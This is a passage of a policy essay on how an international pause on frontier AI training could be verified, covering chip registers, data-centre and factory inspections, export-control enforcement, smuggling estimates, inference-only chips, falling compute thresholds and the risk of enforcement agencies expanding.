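| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 | Chipmakers' revenue, analysts' estimates and capital spending |
| CoreWeave, which rents out computing power | 0.85 | Its own figures for chips and electricity |
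| xAI | 0.55 | Capacity of its two main data centres |
| Chinese customers, not counting smuggled chips | 1.12 | Nvidia's sales to China and Huawei's output |
| Everyone else | 3.36 | What remains after subtracting the others |

An official could register nearly four-fifths of the world's AI computing power by contacting seven companies in one country. Chinese customers own about a quarter of the rest, and smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects and unknown owners hold the remainder.

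The figures come from sales estimates, not from serial numbers. For example, Nvidia said that its largest cloud customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI used analysts' estimates to divide that half among them. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its figures because it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which inflated the "everyone else" group by about 1 million H100-equivalents. That many chips could support several frontier training runs, so an inspectorate would need a much more exact register.

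Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch had located data centres holding only 15 percent of the total, although it looked only for the largest sites. The owner may not be the user either. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, so inspectors would also need cloud companies' customer records.

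The count also goes out of date quickly. In November 2026, Epoch's ownership figures still ended with 2025. That month, Epoch reported that Broadcom, which helps Google make its chips, had shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter. That is a tenth of the total companies had bought by the end of 2025.

### What inspectors would do

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements. In most of them, governments and companies first declare which chips they have and where they keep them. Inspectors then visit the data centres, check the chips against the declaration, and install cameras and devices that measure electricity use and network traffic. Training moves large amounts of data between chips in a regular pattern, so these measurements can reveal a large training run without anyone reading the model's code.

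Inspectors can also check that a company told the truth about a declared run. The company saves copies of the weights at intervals during training and gives inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, which would no longer match if anybody altered the file. Inspectors later choose an interval at random, repeat that stretch of training on the declared data, and see whether they end up with the next saved copy. Large computations rarely repeat exactly, so the two sides would have to agree on how much the results may differ.

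Inspectors would usually need to examine only a sample of chips. Suppose that 1 percent of the chips at a site were used in a forbidden run and that examining a chip always reveals such use. A random sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), whether the site held 30,000 chips or 300,000.

Officials would track each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre, and would normally refuse to let anyone transfer it elsewhere. If a factory refused to allow this tracking, governments would halt its production. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these controls to be more reliable than the search for undeclared chips, which satellites and electricity records can find only at large sites.

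Neither they nor Scher and colleagues estimate how many inspectors this would take. As a rough comparison, the IAEA's nuclear safeguards department has about 0.7 staff and €127,000 a year for each facility it covers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres drew more than 10 megawatts, the level at which satellites can usually recognise them. At the IAEA's rate, inspecting these sites would take about 230 to 920 people and cost €43 million to €168 million a year.

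The number of inspectors needed could be much higher. Companies have built many more data centres since 2023, although not all of them contain AI chips. Nuclear inspectors also leave after a visit, but the agreement Scher and colleagues drafted calls for constant monitoring. If one American and one Chinese inspector were always on duty, each site would need about ten people, for a total of 3,350 to 13,250.

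Even 13,250 inspectors at €150,000 each would cost about €2 billion a year, while Microsoft alone spent about $110 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Epoch. As with the arms treaties that Coe and Vaynman studied, governments are more likely to object to what inspectors would see than to the expense.

### What American export controls have achieved

American controls on chip sales are the closest available test. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces them, along with limits on many other goods. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the bureau grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024 but had no long-term plan for how many people it needed. The bureau spent most of its recent budget increases on enforcing the controls against Russia and on a new office for the security of communications technology.

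In June 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security had 12 officers abroad to check what foreign buyers did with American goods, and it wanted 30 (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025). The bureau asked for $303 million and 830 positions for fiscal 2026 (*BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, 2025), and Congress provided $235 million (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026). For fiscal 2027 it wants $450 million and 1,077 positions, including 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more officers abroad (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*).

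Officials and their critics disagree about how well the bureau is doing. Its head, Kessler, told Congress on 14 July that penalties had been "anemic" before the Trump administration and that enforcement was now stronger (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). Two weeks later the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) wrote to him about reports that the bureau had stopped issuing licences on time and was failing in its mission. Neither is neutral, since Kessler was asking for money and the senator belongs to the opposing party.

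The best outside evidence is the estimated number of chips that reached China illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. The median estimate equals about a third of China's AI computing power and about 3 percent of the world's.

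Prosecutors have brought cases over a small part of this trade. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. A 2026 indictment accuses several employees of the American server maker Super Micro of shipping Nvidia servers worth at least $500 million, and possibly as much as $2.5 billion, to China. At $50,000 a chip, that would be 10,000 to 50,000 chips.

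In 2026 the US government also loosened one limit on China's access to chips and tightened another. It licensed exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip it had previously banned. Early that year, Chinese companies could still legally rent advanced American chips in data centres abroad, but the rules of 16 November restricted this. Both changes had as much to do with trade as with enforcement.

In some ways, a worldwide moratorium would be easier to enforce than export controls. Export officers are trying to keep chips out of one country whose government wants them, while buyers almost everywhere else can own chips legally and don't have to report where they go. If every country registered its chips, a missing shipment would be much easier to notice. Epoch cites an allegation that a Singaporean cloud company's data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had ordered. A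 register and a site visit would expose that kind of gap.

A moratorium would also have to meet a higher standard than export controls, which can succeed by making China's AI industry smaller and slower than it would otherwise be, even if many chips leak. A ban on training fails if somebody gathers enough leaked chips in one place for a forbidden run. Running at practical speeds, 660,000 H100s could do 10^26 FLOP of training in a little over four days, though smuggled chips are presumably scattered among many buyers who could not easily combine them.

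*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could report their own location, which could let owners prove that the chips had not gone to a forbidden buyer. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to travel there and back, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from no more than 1,000 kilometres away. This would reduce the need for officers abroad, but most of the chips already sold were not designed for it.

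### What inspections would expose

In a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, Mark Daley explains why governments might refuse inspections they could easily afford. Daley imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. Such an agreement would be weaker than a moratorium, since both countries could continue training, but inspectors would still need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are doing.

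The same chips may serve a company's customers, its researchers, an intelligence agency and the armed forces. A rival country's inspectors could check one training run and learn which sites are used for military work, how quickly the country could assemble more computing power and where its bottlenecks are. They might also learn how a leading AI company organises its research, which is highly valuable commercial information.

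Daley argues that better technology can make inspections more likely to expose secrets. AI can help inspectors find a forbidden run in a mass of data, but it can also find secrets in data that looks harmless. Routine reports could show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images and job advertisements. The inspected country must also consider what future AI systems might extract from records that its rival keeps.

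Daley wants monitoring systems that separate proof of compliance from other information and let the inspected country check exactly what has left the site. He writes that it "remains conjecture" whether anyone can build such a system to withstand a hostile state. This is the same problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. In 1987 a sensor solved it for missiles by measuring the one feature that distinguished the banned type, but nobody has yet found an equally simple feature that distinguishes a forbidden training run.

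Engineers hope to do something similar with cryptography. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes secure hardware that would accompany each AI chip and examine the chip's work. Inspectors could then learn whether the work followed the rules without seeing the data or the code. The hardware could, for example, confirm that a developer had not used a forbidden training method, or block a large computation that lacked a valid licence.

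The report expressed confidence that some version would work but identified several remaining technical problems. Two years later the tools were still not ready. Fithian, who supports a pause, told Nautilus that they would probably take some time to become "really solid". Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open whether devices outside the chip could reliably monitor all the older chips that lack secure hardware.

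Even after devices for monitoring chips are finished, using them would require unusual trust from both countries. The inspecting country would have to believe that its rival had not tampered with the devices, and the inspected country would have to believe that they contained no hidden way to spy. Both could examine the design and take apart a random sample. But these devices are themselves complicated computers, so they would be harder to check than missile sensors.

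A stricter agreement can sometimes reveal less to inspectors. If a site has to switch off its chips, inspectors need only confirm that the chips draw no power, and they learn nothing about anyone's software. But the country also loses every other use of those chips, which is why most proposals allow companies to keep running existing models.

### Chips that run models but cannot train them

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed building the limit into the chips. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips. Inference means running a finished model, such as when a chatbot answers a question. The researchers think a pause enforced this way could last about ten years.

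During inference, data passes through the model in one direction and the weights stay the same. Training also requires working backwards through the model to calculate how much each weight contributed to an error, adjusting billions of weights, and sharing the results among thousands of chips. Chip designers could leave out the operations that only training needs, or make them too slow to be practical. They could also build one approved model's weights permanently into the circuits, so that the chip could run only that model.

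Eichengreen and his colleagues write in Mint that chips built for a single model already exist but have not sold widely, because developers replace their models often. A pause on new models would make these chips a better investment. A few internationally supervised research centres could keep chips that can train models and use them for declared scientific work.

Requiring chips that can't train a frontier model would move much of the enforcement from data centres to factories. At a data centre full of ordinary chips, inspectors have to find out what each chip has been doing. With restricted chips, they would have little reason to ask, and a company or an army could keep its work private. Officials would do the important check earlier, by comparing a chip's design with the approved one and testing samples from the production line.

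*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists measures that would fit such a plan. Officials would watch for new factories being built, restrict lithography machines and silicon wafers, and inspect existing factories to make sure they produced only authorised designs. They could use satellite images and electricity use to confirm that a factory had closed.

Inspectors at chip factories would have to count wafers very accurately. A standard wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of an H100, and if 50 of them work, 100,000 processors need 2,000 wafers. A plant that handles 100,000 wafers a month could supply those by diverting 2 percent of one month's output. Large plutonium plants pose a similar problem, because small measurement errors can hide enough material for a bomb. But a cheat would also need about 500,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, since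 each H100 uses five, and somewhere to package them with the processors. Inspectors who compared the records of the wafer, memory and packaging suppliers would have a good chance of noticing the diversion.

Some of the same infrastructure also makes processors for phones. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies claims that "fairly minimal monitoring" of a few suppliers could prevent secret production and that officials could tell the two kinds of chip apart. The small number of sites supports this, but the inspectors would need to know a great deal about chip design. They would also see manufacturing methods that TSMC and its rivals guard closely, so Daley's objection would still apply, but only to a few manufacturers instead of everyone who uses a large data centre.

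Scher and colleagues suggest banning the production of all new AI chips if this monitoring fails. Officials would still have to check that the factories were closed or making something else, but they would no longer need to distinguish one AI chip from another.

Nobody has shown that an inference-only chip would withstand a determined attempt to train on it. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rated the idea's feasibility as medium and estimated that it would take one to four years to develop. They warned that engineers could probably adapt some existing inference chips for training with little effort. New chips would have to be designed to perform poorly at training, and a government that wanted to cheat could assign many skilled people to getting around the restriction.

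The existing chips are a bigger problem at the start. The researchers would register them, monitor them and gradually retire them as the new ones arrived. If owners scrapped a fifth of the remaining chips each year, the 20 million H100-equivalents would fall to about 6.6 million after five years and 2.1 million after ten. Owners might well keep them longer once they could not buy replacements. Epoch already assumes that CoreWeave will retire none of its chips in 2026, because demand for older ones is strong. An agreement would probably have to require owners to destroy the chips on a schedule, and it would still need data-centre inspectors until they did.

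Fithian argues that cheating on the necessary scale would be very hard to hide. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship model, on more than 100,000 chips at one site in Texas for four to six months. Epoch counts 100,000 chips of the kind installed there as roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents, and its median estimate of the chips smuggled into China is more than twice that. A cheat would still have to bring the chips together and power them for months, which is much harder to hide than owning them, but inspectors would need a far better census of existing chips than today's.

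The researchers studied only a pause that the United States and China both want, if each can confirm that the other is complying. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher and one of Eichengreen's co-authors, told Nautilus that finding the political will to begin may be the hardest part. The plan would also give the developers of approved models a protected market for years, so governments might have to regulate their prices.

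In the economic model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a pause can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. As computing power accumulates, however, a country that cheats can secretly reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves its rival less time to respond. Cooperation can last for 18.9 months in one of the paper's examples, though that figure depends on the example's assumptions. Halting production of training chips early could help, because it would slow the growth in computing power that shortens the time to respond.

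## How long narrow control of AI could last, and what would have to replace it

Inspectors could control frontier AI by counting chips, but only as long as training a frontier model takes many chips. Better algorithms keep reducing that number, so a ban that starts with a few hundred large sites might have to extend to small ones, and eventually to home computers or to researchers. How soon that happens depends on how small a site inspectors can find and how fast algorithms improve during the ban.

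### The task that fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute threshold into three tasks: watching the chips inspectors know about, tracking new ones as factories make them, and finding any that owners have hidden. They then ask how far the threshold can fall before each task becomes impossible.

Inspectors could still monitor known chips at any threshold, though a lower one would mean more sites and higher costs. If they cannot tell what a site is doing, they can have its power cut, which works as well for 100 chips as for 100,000. Tracking new chips should also keep working for years, because so few factories can make them. Small secret factories might eventually become worthwhile, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to be easier to find than the data centres they would supply.

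Finding hidden chips gets much harder as sites shrink. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | Known data centres worldwide at least this large | Can outsiders recognise the site? |
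|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Much less often |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Hardly ever |

The evidence for a floor of 10,000 H100-equivalents is thin, because it comes from one public project that uses software to find data centres in satellite images. The software identified every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Deliberate concealment would raise the floor, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. They also leave out legal obstacles, consumer graphics cards, and how the United States and China would check each other's searches.

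If officials tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, at the start. Any chips they missed would wear out, but better algorithms would more than make up for the losses. If a fifth of the hidden chips failed each year while algorithms became three times as efficient, the amount of work the remaining chips could do would multiply by 2.4 each year.

### From 79,000 chips to 10,000

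Suppose governments want to prevent AI abilities that would take 10^27 FLOP of training to reach with today's methods. GPT-6 Astra's training run was roughly that size, if William Fithian's estimate of its chips and training time is right. At 40 percent of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 1.26 × 10^22 a year, so a one-year run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 79,000 H100s.

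If better algorithms divide the compute needed by r each year, the number of chips N needed after t years is:

N = 79,000 / r^t

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until the run fits on 10,000 chips | On 1,000 chips | On 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.0 | 6.3 | 9.6 |
| 3-fold | 1.9 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| 6-fold | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 16-fold | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 60-fold | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

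The starting figure matters as much as the rate of improvement, and nobody knows what it is. If the dangerous abilities needed 10^29 FLOP, a threefold yearly improvement would take 4.2 years longer to bring the run down to 10,000 chips. If they needed only 10^26, about 7,900 chips would be enough today.

The example also assumes conditions that favor the inspectors. A cheater who could wait two years for the result would need only half as many chips. Newer chips do more work per watt, so 10,000 H100-equivalents will fit into smaller buildings that use less electricity. And if someone could hide a site with nearly 100,000 H100s, inspectors might already miss the run in the example.

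### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold improvement a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares two families of open models and estimates about 3.5-fold.

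Two estimates from December 2025 use newer models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They rated each model's ability and each test's difficulty so that a model should score 50 percent on a test whose difficulty equals its ability. Researchers can then compare models that were never given the same test. They found faster improvement than earlier studies had, but considered the results broadly consistent.

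MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a far higher estimate, with catch-up progress of 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. Catch-up progress measures how much less compute developers need to match an ability somebody has already reached. The estimate also includes improvements in the later stages of training, while the 2024 study focused mainly on the first stage.

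Catch-up progress is the relevant measure for a ban on repeating what the leading companies have already done. It is less informative about abilities that no model has yet. The figure may be too high, because developers increasingly tune models to do well on popular tests and newer models often use more computing power to answer each question.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, though different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also says that most of the gain may come from better training data. If so, limits on algorithm research would miss much of the progress, because companies could keep improving their data for lawful purposes.

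All these rates come from years in which companies kept using more computing power, so progress might slow during a pause. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that a few changes produced most of the gains and that they help large training runs much more than small ones. The switch to the transformer design accounts for 72 percent of the measured improvement at 2023 scales, in logarithmic terms. The 2024 study estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but for runs of only 10^16 FLOP the gain could be as little as 20-fold.

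MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the same researchers, suggests that much apparent progress in algorithms may come from growth in computing power. If so, a cap on training runs would remove part of the cause of that progress. A 20-fold gain over ten years is only 1.35-fold a year, and at that rate the run in the example would take 6.9 years to fit on 10,000 chips. This illustration is optimistic because a cheater's run would be far larger than 10^16 FLOP.

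Researchers also need chips to test new ideas. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a University of Chicago team's finding that the largest past advances took a lot of computing power to develop and validate. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts expects money and talent to leave the field as well.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* is less sure that a fixed supply of chips would stop progress. More efficient algorithms also mean that experiments need less compute, so researchers could run more experiments on the same chips. The paper considers a future in which AI systems do the research themselves. A pause on training would not prevent this if existing models were already good enough. A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress, but how much depends heavily on what researchers and existing models are still allowed to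 do.

### The time left to respond

Finding a secret project is useful only if the other country can respond before the project succeeds. Gan models how the time available to respond shrinks during a pause. In his main example, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop developing AI. If the follower began cheating at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, longer than its six-month lag, because it makes most of its progress by copying the leader and has less to copy as it gets closer.

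Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months, so a secret project takes less time the later it starts. A project begun one year into the pause would take 8.6 months to catch up, and one begun after two years would take 5.7 months, even though neither side's best permitted model has changed.

Gan then assigns values to the possible outcomes. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0 and a successful secret advance 3.2. A cheat who is caught in time ends up in the race. If p is the chance of catching the cheat in time, cheating does not pay when:

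p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

The chance must therefore be at least 32 percent. Inspectors with less time to respond need more intensive monitoring to reach it, but neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. In the main example, the required monitoring costs more than that once the time to respond falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9.

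If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can hold through month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause. The model does not apply after that, because too little of the pause is left for a secret project to catch up, so cooperation may continue. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries would never agree to the pause.

Gan assumed these values and costs, so the dates are not forecasts, and small changes to the assumptions shift them considerably. If computing power doubled every three months, or if the leader took two months to restart its own programme, the limit would come at month 10.9. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months at the start, so at the original monitoring cost the agreement would never hold. The costs also leave out the risk that inspections would expose military and commercial secrets, which Coe and Vaynman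 consider the main obstacle to arms control.

In theory, a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. That is very little protection if one success could be catastrophic.

The conclusion that the time to respond shrinks is more reliable than any of the dates. Even if governments limited chip production, better algorithms would reduce the number of chips a secret project needs.

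### Lower thresholds and home computers

The simplest response is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and having governments meet at least once a year to review the limit, which he expected them to lower. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP after five years and 1.7 × 10^19 after ten. One H100 chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed could reach the five-year limit in four months and the ten-year limit in 12 hours.

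Lowering the size threshold for inspection quickly increases the number of sites that inspectors must visit. At the nuclear inspectorate's rate of 0.7 staff per site, data centres above 0.1 megawatts would need 7,000 to 21,000 staff, compared with 230 to 920 for those above 10 megawatts. Not all of these sites contain AI chips, but the count also misses chips in ordinary offices and laboratories. Inspection at the lower threshold would still not require entering anyone's home, but it would involve many more universities and small companies.

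A low initial threshold would ban more useful work, though it would not need to change more often. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four specify a limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At a threefold yearly improvement, that range corresponds to about six years of progress.

Eventually the limit would reach ordinary computers. In their 2025 draft agreement, Scher and colleagues warn that if current trends continue, widespread consumer machines could become dangerous. They doubt officials could monitor these machines and think it would be wrong to try. Koopmanschap and Barten add that new training methods could let scattered machines work together over slower connections, though nobody has shown that this works for a frontier model.

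Manufacturers might be able to limit consumer hardware before selling it, so officials would not have to inspect it later. In 2021 Nvidia sold gaming cards that slowed down when they detected a common type of cryptocurrency mining. By May 2022, miners had found a way to restore full speed. A limit on AI training would face more determined opponents, and millions of people would still own older cards without it. If the limits failed, officials would have to register home computers or monitor what people ran on them, which is close to the enforcement Matthew Barnett fears.

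### Limits on research

Governments could go longer without monitoring home computers if they slowed the research that makes small machines powerful. Scher and colleagues propose slowing it partly because progress can come in sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the average rate. Such a jump could make a threshold fail before governments reach their next annual revision.

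The draft agreement divides restricted research into controlled work, which governments would monitor, and prohibited work, which countries could not fund, teach or publish. A division of the technical body could update these definitions as AI changed. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs that the agreement allows, since a new method would be evidence of illegal research. They would do this at registered sites and would not need to follow researchers.

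Small groups would be much harder to find. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers might work unnoticed on a different approach to AI. If officials had to look beyond the 5,000 or so technical staff at the leading companies, they would soon face a far larger population. The draft's estimates include about a million employees at hardware companies and several million people or more with basic technical knowledge of AI.

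The boundary between permitted and banned research would also be hard to draw. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that researchers studying how existing models work might discover more efficient ways to build them. The same research could help make AI safe. Officials would have to judge an experiment by what it might reveal, as American officials now do for gain-of-function research.

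Scher and colleagues point to American laws that already restrict research. One is the 1946 "born secret" rule on nuclear weapons, whose constitutionality the courts have never settled. In the 1979 *Progressive* case, a judge blocked an article on the hydrogen bomb for about six months, although its author said he had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case before any higher court ruled on the law.

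The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government bar patent applicants from disclosing or using their inventions. In recent years, more than 5,000 secrecy orders have been in force at a time. In 1978 officials imposed one on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device, but withdrew it within months, after protests.

Both laws had advantages that a ban on AI research would lack. Bomb designers mostly worked for governments and needed scarce material to test their ideas. Patent applicants bring their inventions to a government office, so officials do not have to search for them. An AI researcher can post a method online or keep it as a company secret without asking anyone. The government also can't rely on withdrawing grants, as it did for gain-of-function research, because private companies fund most frontier AI.

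American free-speech law would probably protect publications more than experiments. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying censorship in advance. A law against publishing general research on AI would meet the same objection and would cover far more than one set of documents.

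Courts sometimes accept limits on sharing knowledge. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups training or expert advice, even for peaceful purposes. That ban covers help for specific groups and leaves people free to speak independently, so the ruling offers limited support for censoring research papers. If Congress instead banned running certain experiments on registered chips, the law would be more likely to survive a court challenge, since it would mainly regulate what companies do with their machines.

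Governments can also pay researchers to do other work, which requires no police. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which governments established in the 1990s to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $500,000 each would cost $2.5 billion a year. Some would refuse, and new people would learn the field, but the offer would leave fewer experts looking for illegal work.

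### Whether the agencies would keep growing

An agency that starts by inspecting large data centres could later use its powers for other purposes. American drug enforcement is a worrying precedent. The Federal Bureau of Narcotics, founded in 1930 to enforce existing drug laws, campaigned for federal restrictions on marijuana, which Congress passed in 1937. Its eventual successor, the Drug Enforcement Administration, grew from about 2,900 employees in 1973 to about 10,000.

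Surveillance powers can expand without many new staff. The Patriot Act of 2001 let American investigators demand business records for terrorism cases. From 2006, the National Security Agency used that power to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls, and most of the public learned of this only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. The phone companies already had the records, so the agency could collect them without sending officers to people's homes. Cloud companies have similar records of who uses AI and for what.

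Other enforcement bodies have stayed small or shrunk. The Ozone Secretariat still has only 17 posts, even though governments have added a new group of chemicals to its treaty. The chemical weapons inspectorate carries out fewer industry inspections than it did before the COVID-19 pandemic. Inspections under the 1987 missile treaty ended in 2001, after the 13 years the treaty allowed. The American agency that carried them out also took on inspections under other treaties and became part of a larger defence agency in 1998, so its staff and skills did not simply disappear.

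These examples are too few to show how often agencies expand, but the reasons one stayed small and the other grew matter for AI. Ozone officials needed no large police force because most customers switched to substitutes. Drug police faced continuing demand and suppliers who kept finding new methods. An AI inspectorate might begin like the ozone officials and become more like the drug police, because its original limit would stop working as algorithms improved. Its staff would then have a legitimate reason to ask for more powers every year.

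The draft agreement makes such growth easier by allowing the technical body to change the thresholds and the definition of restricted research, although a member of the Executive Council can challenge a change. Governments could instead set a minimum size in law, such as 1,000 H100-equivalents, and require each national legislature to vote again before inspectors could look at anything smaller. They could also forbid inspectors to read users' messages or pass records to the police for other investigations. An independent auditor would need access to the inspectors' files to check that the inspectors followed these rules.

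The drawback of such limits is that potential cheats can learn from them what inspectors may not examine. The limits could also prevent a quick response if a new algorithm suddenly made much smaller sites dangerous. An emergency power could cover that case, provided it ended automatically after a few months unless legislators renewed it.

Expiry dates have a mixed record. The Patriot Act's power to obtain business records was due to expire in 2005. Congress renewed it repeatedly, ended its use for mass collection of phone records in 2015 and let it lapse in 2020. American invention secrecy orders normally last a year, but officials can keep renewing them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a 25-year term, and its members made it permanent when that term ended in 1995. Officials must ask for an extension when there is an expiry date, but legislators may approve it without much scrutiny.

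An end date could also make cheating less attractive. In Gan's model, a secret project is worthwhile only if it catches up before the other country restarts, so an earlier scheduled restart leaves less time to cheat. But both countries would prepare for the end and could then advance very quickly. If nobody had made advanced AI safe by then, supporters of the ban would want to extend it just as enforcement was becoming most intrusive.
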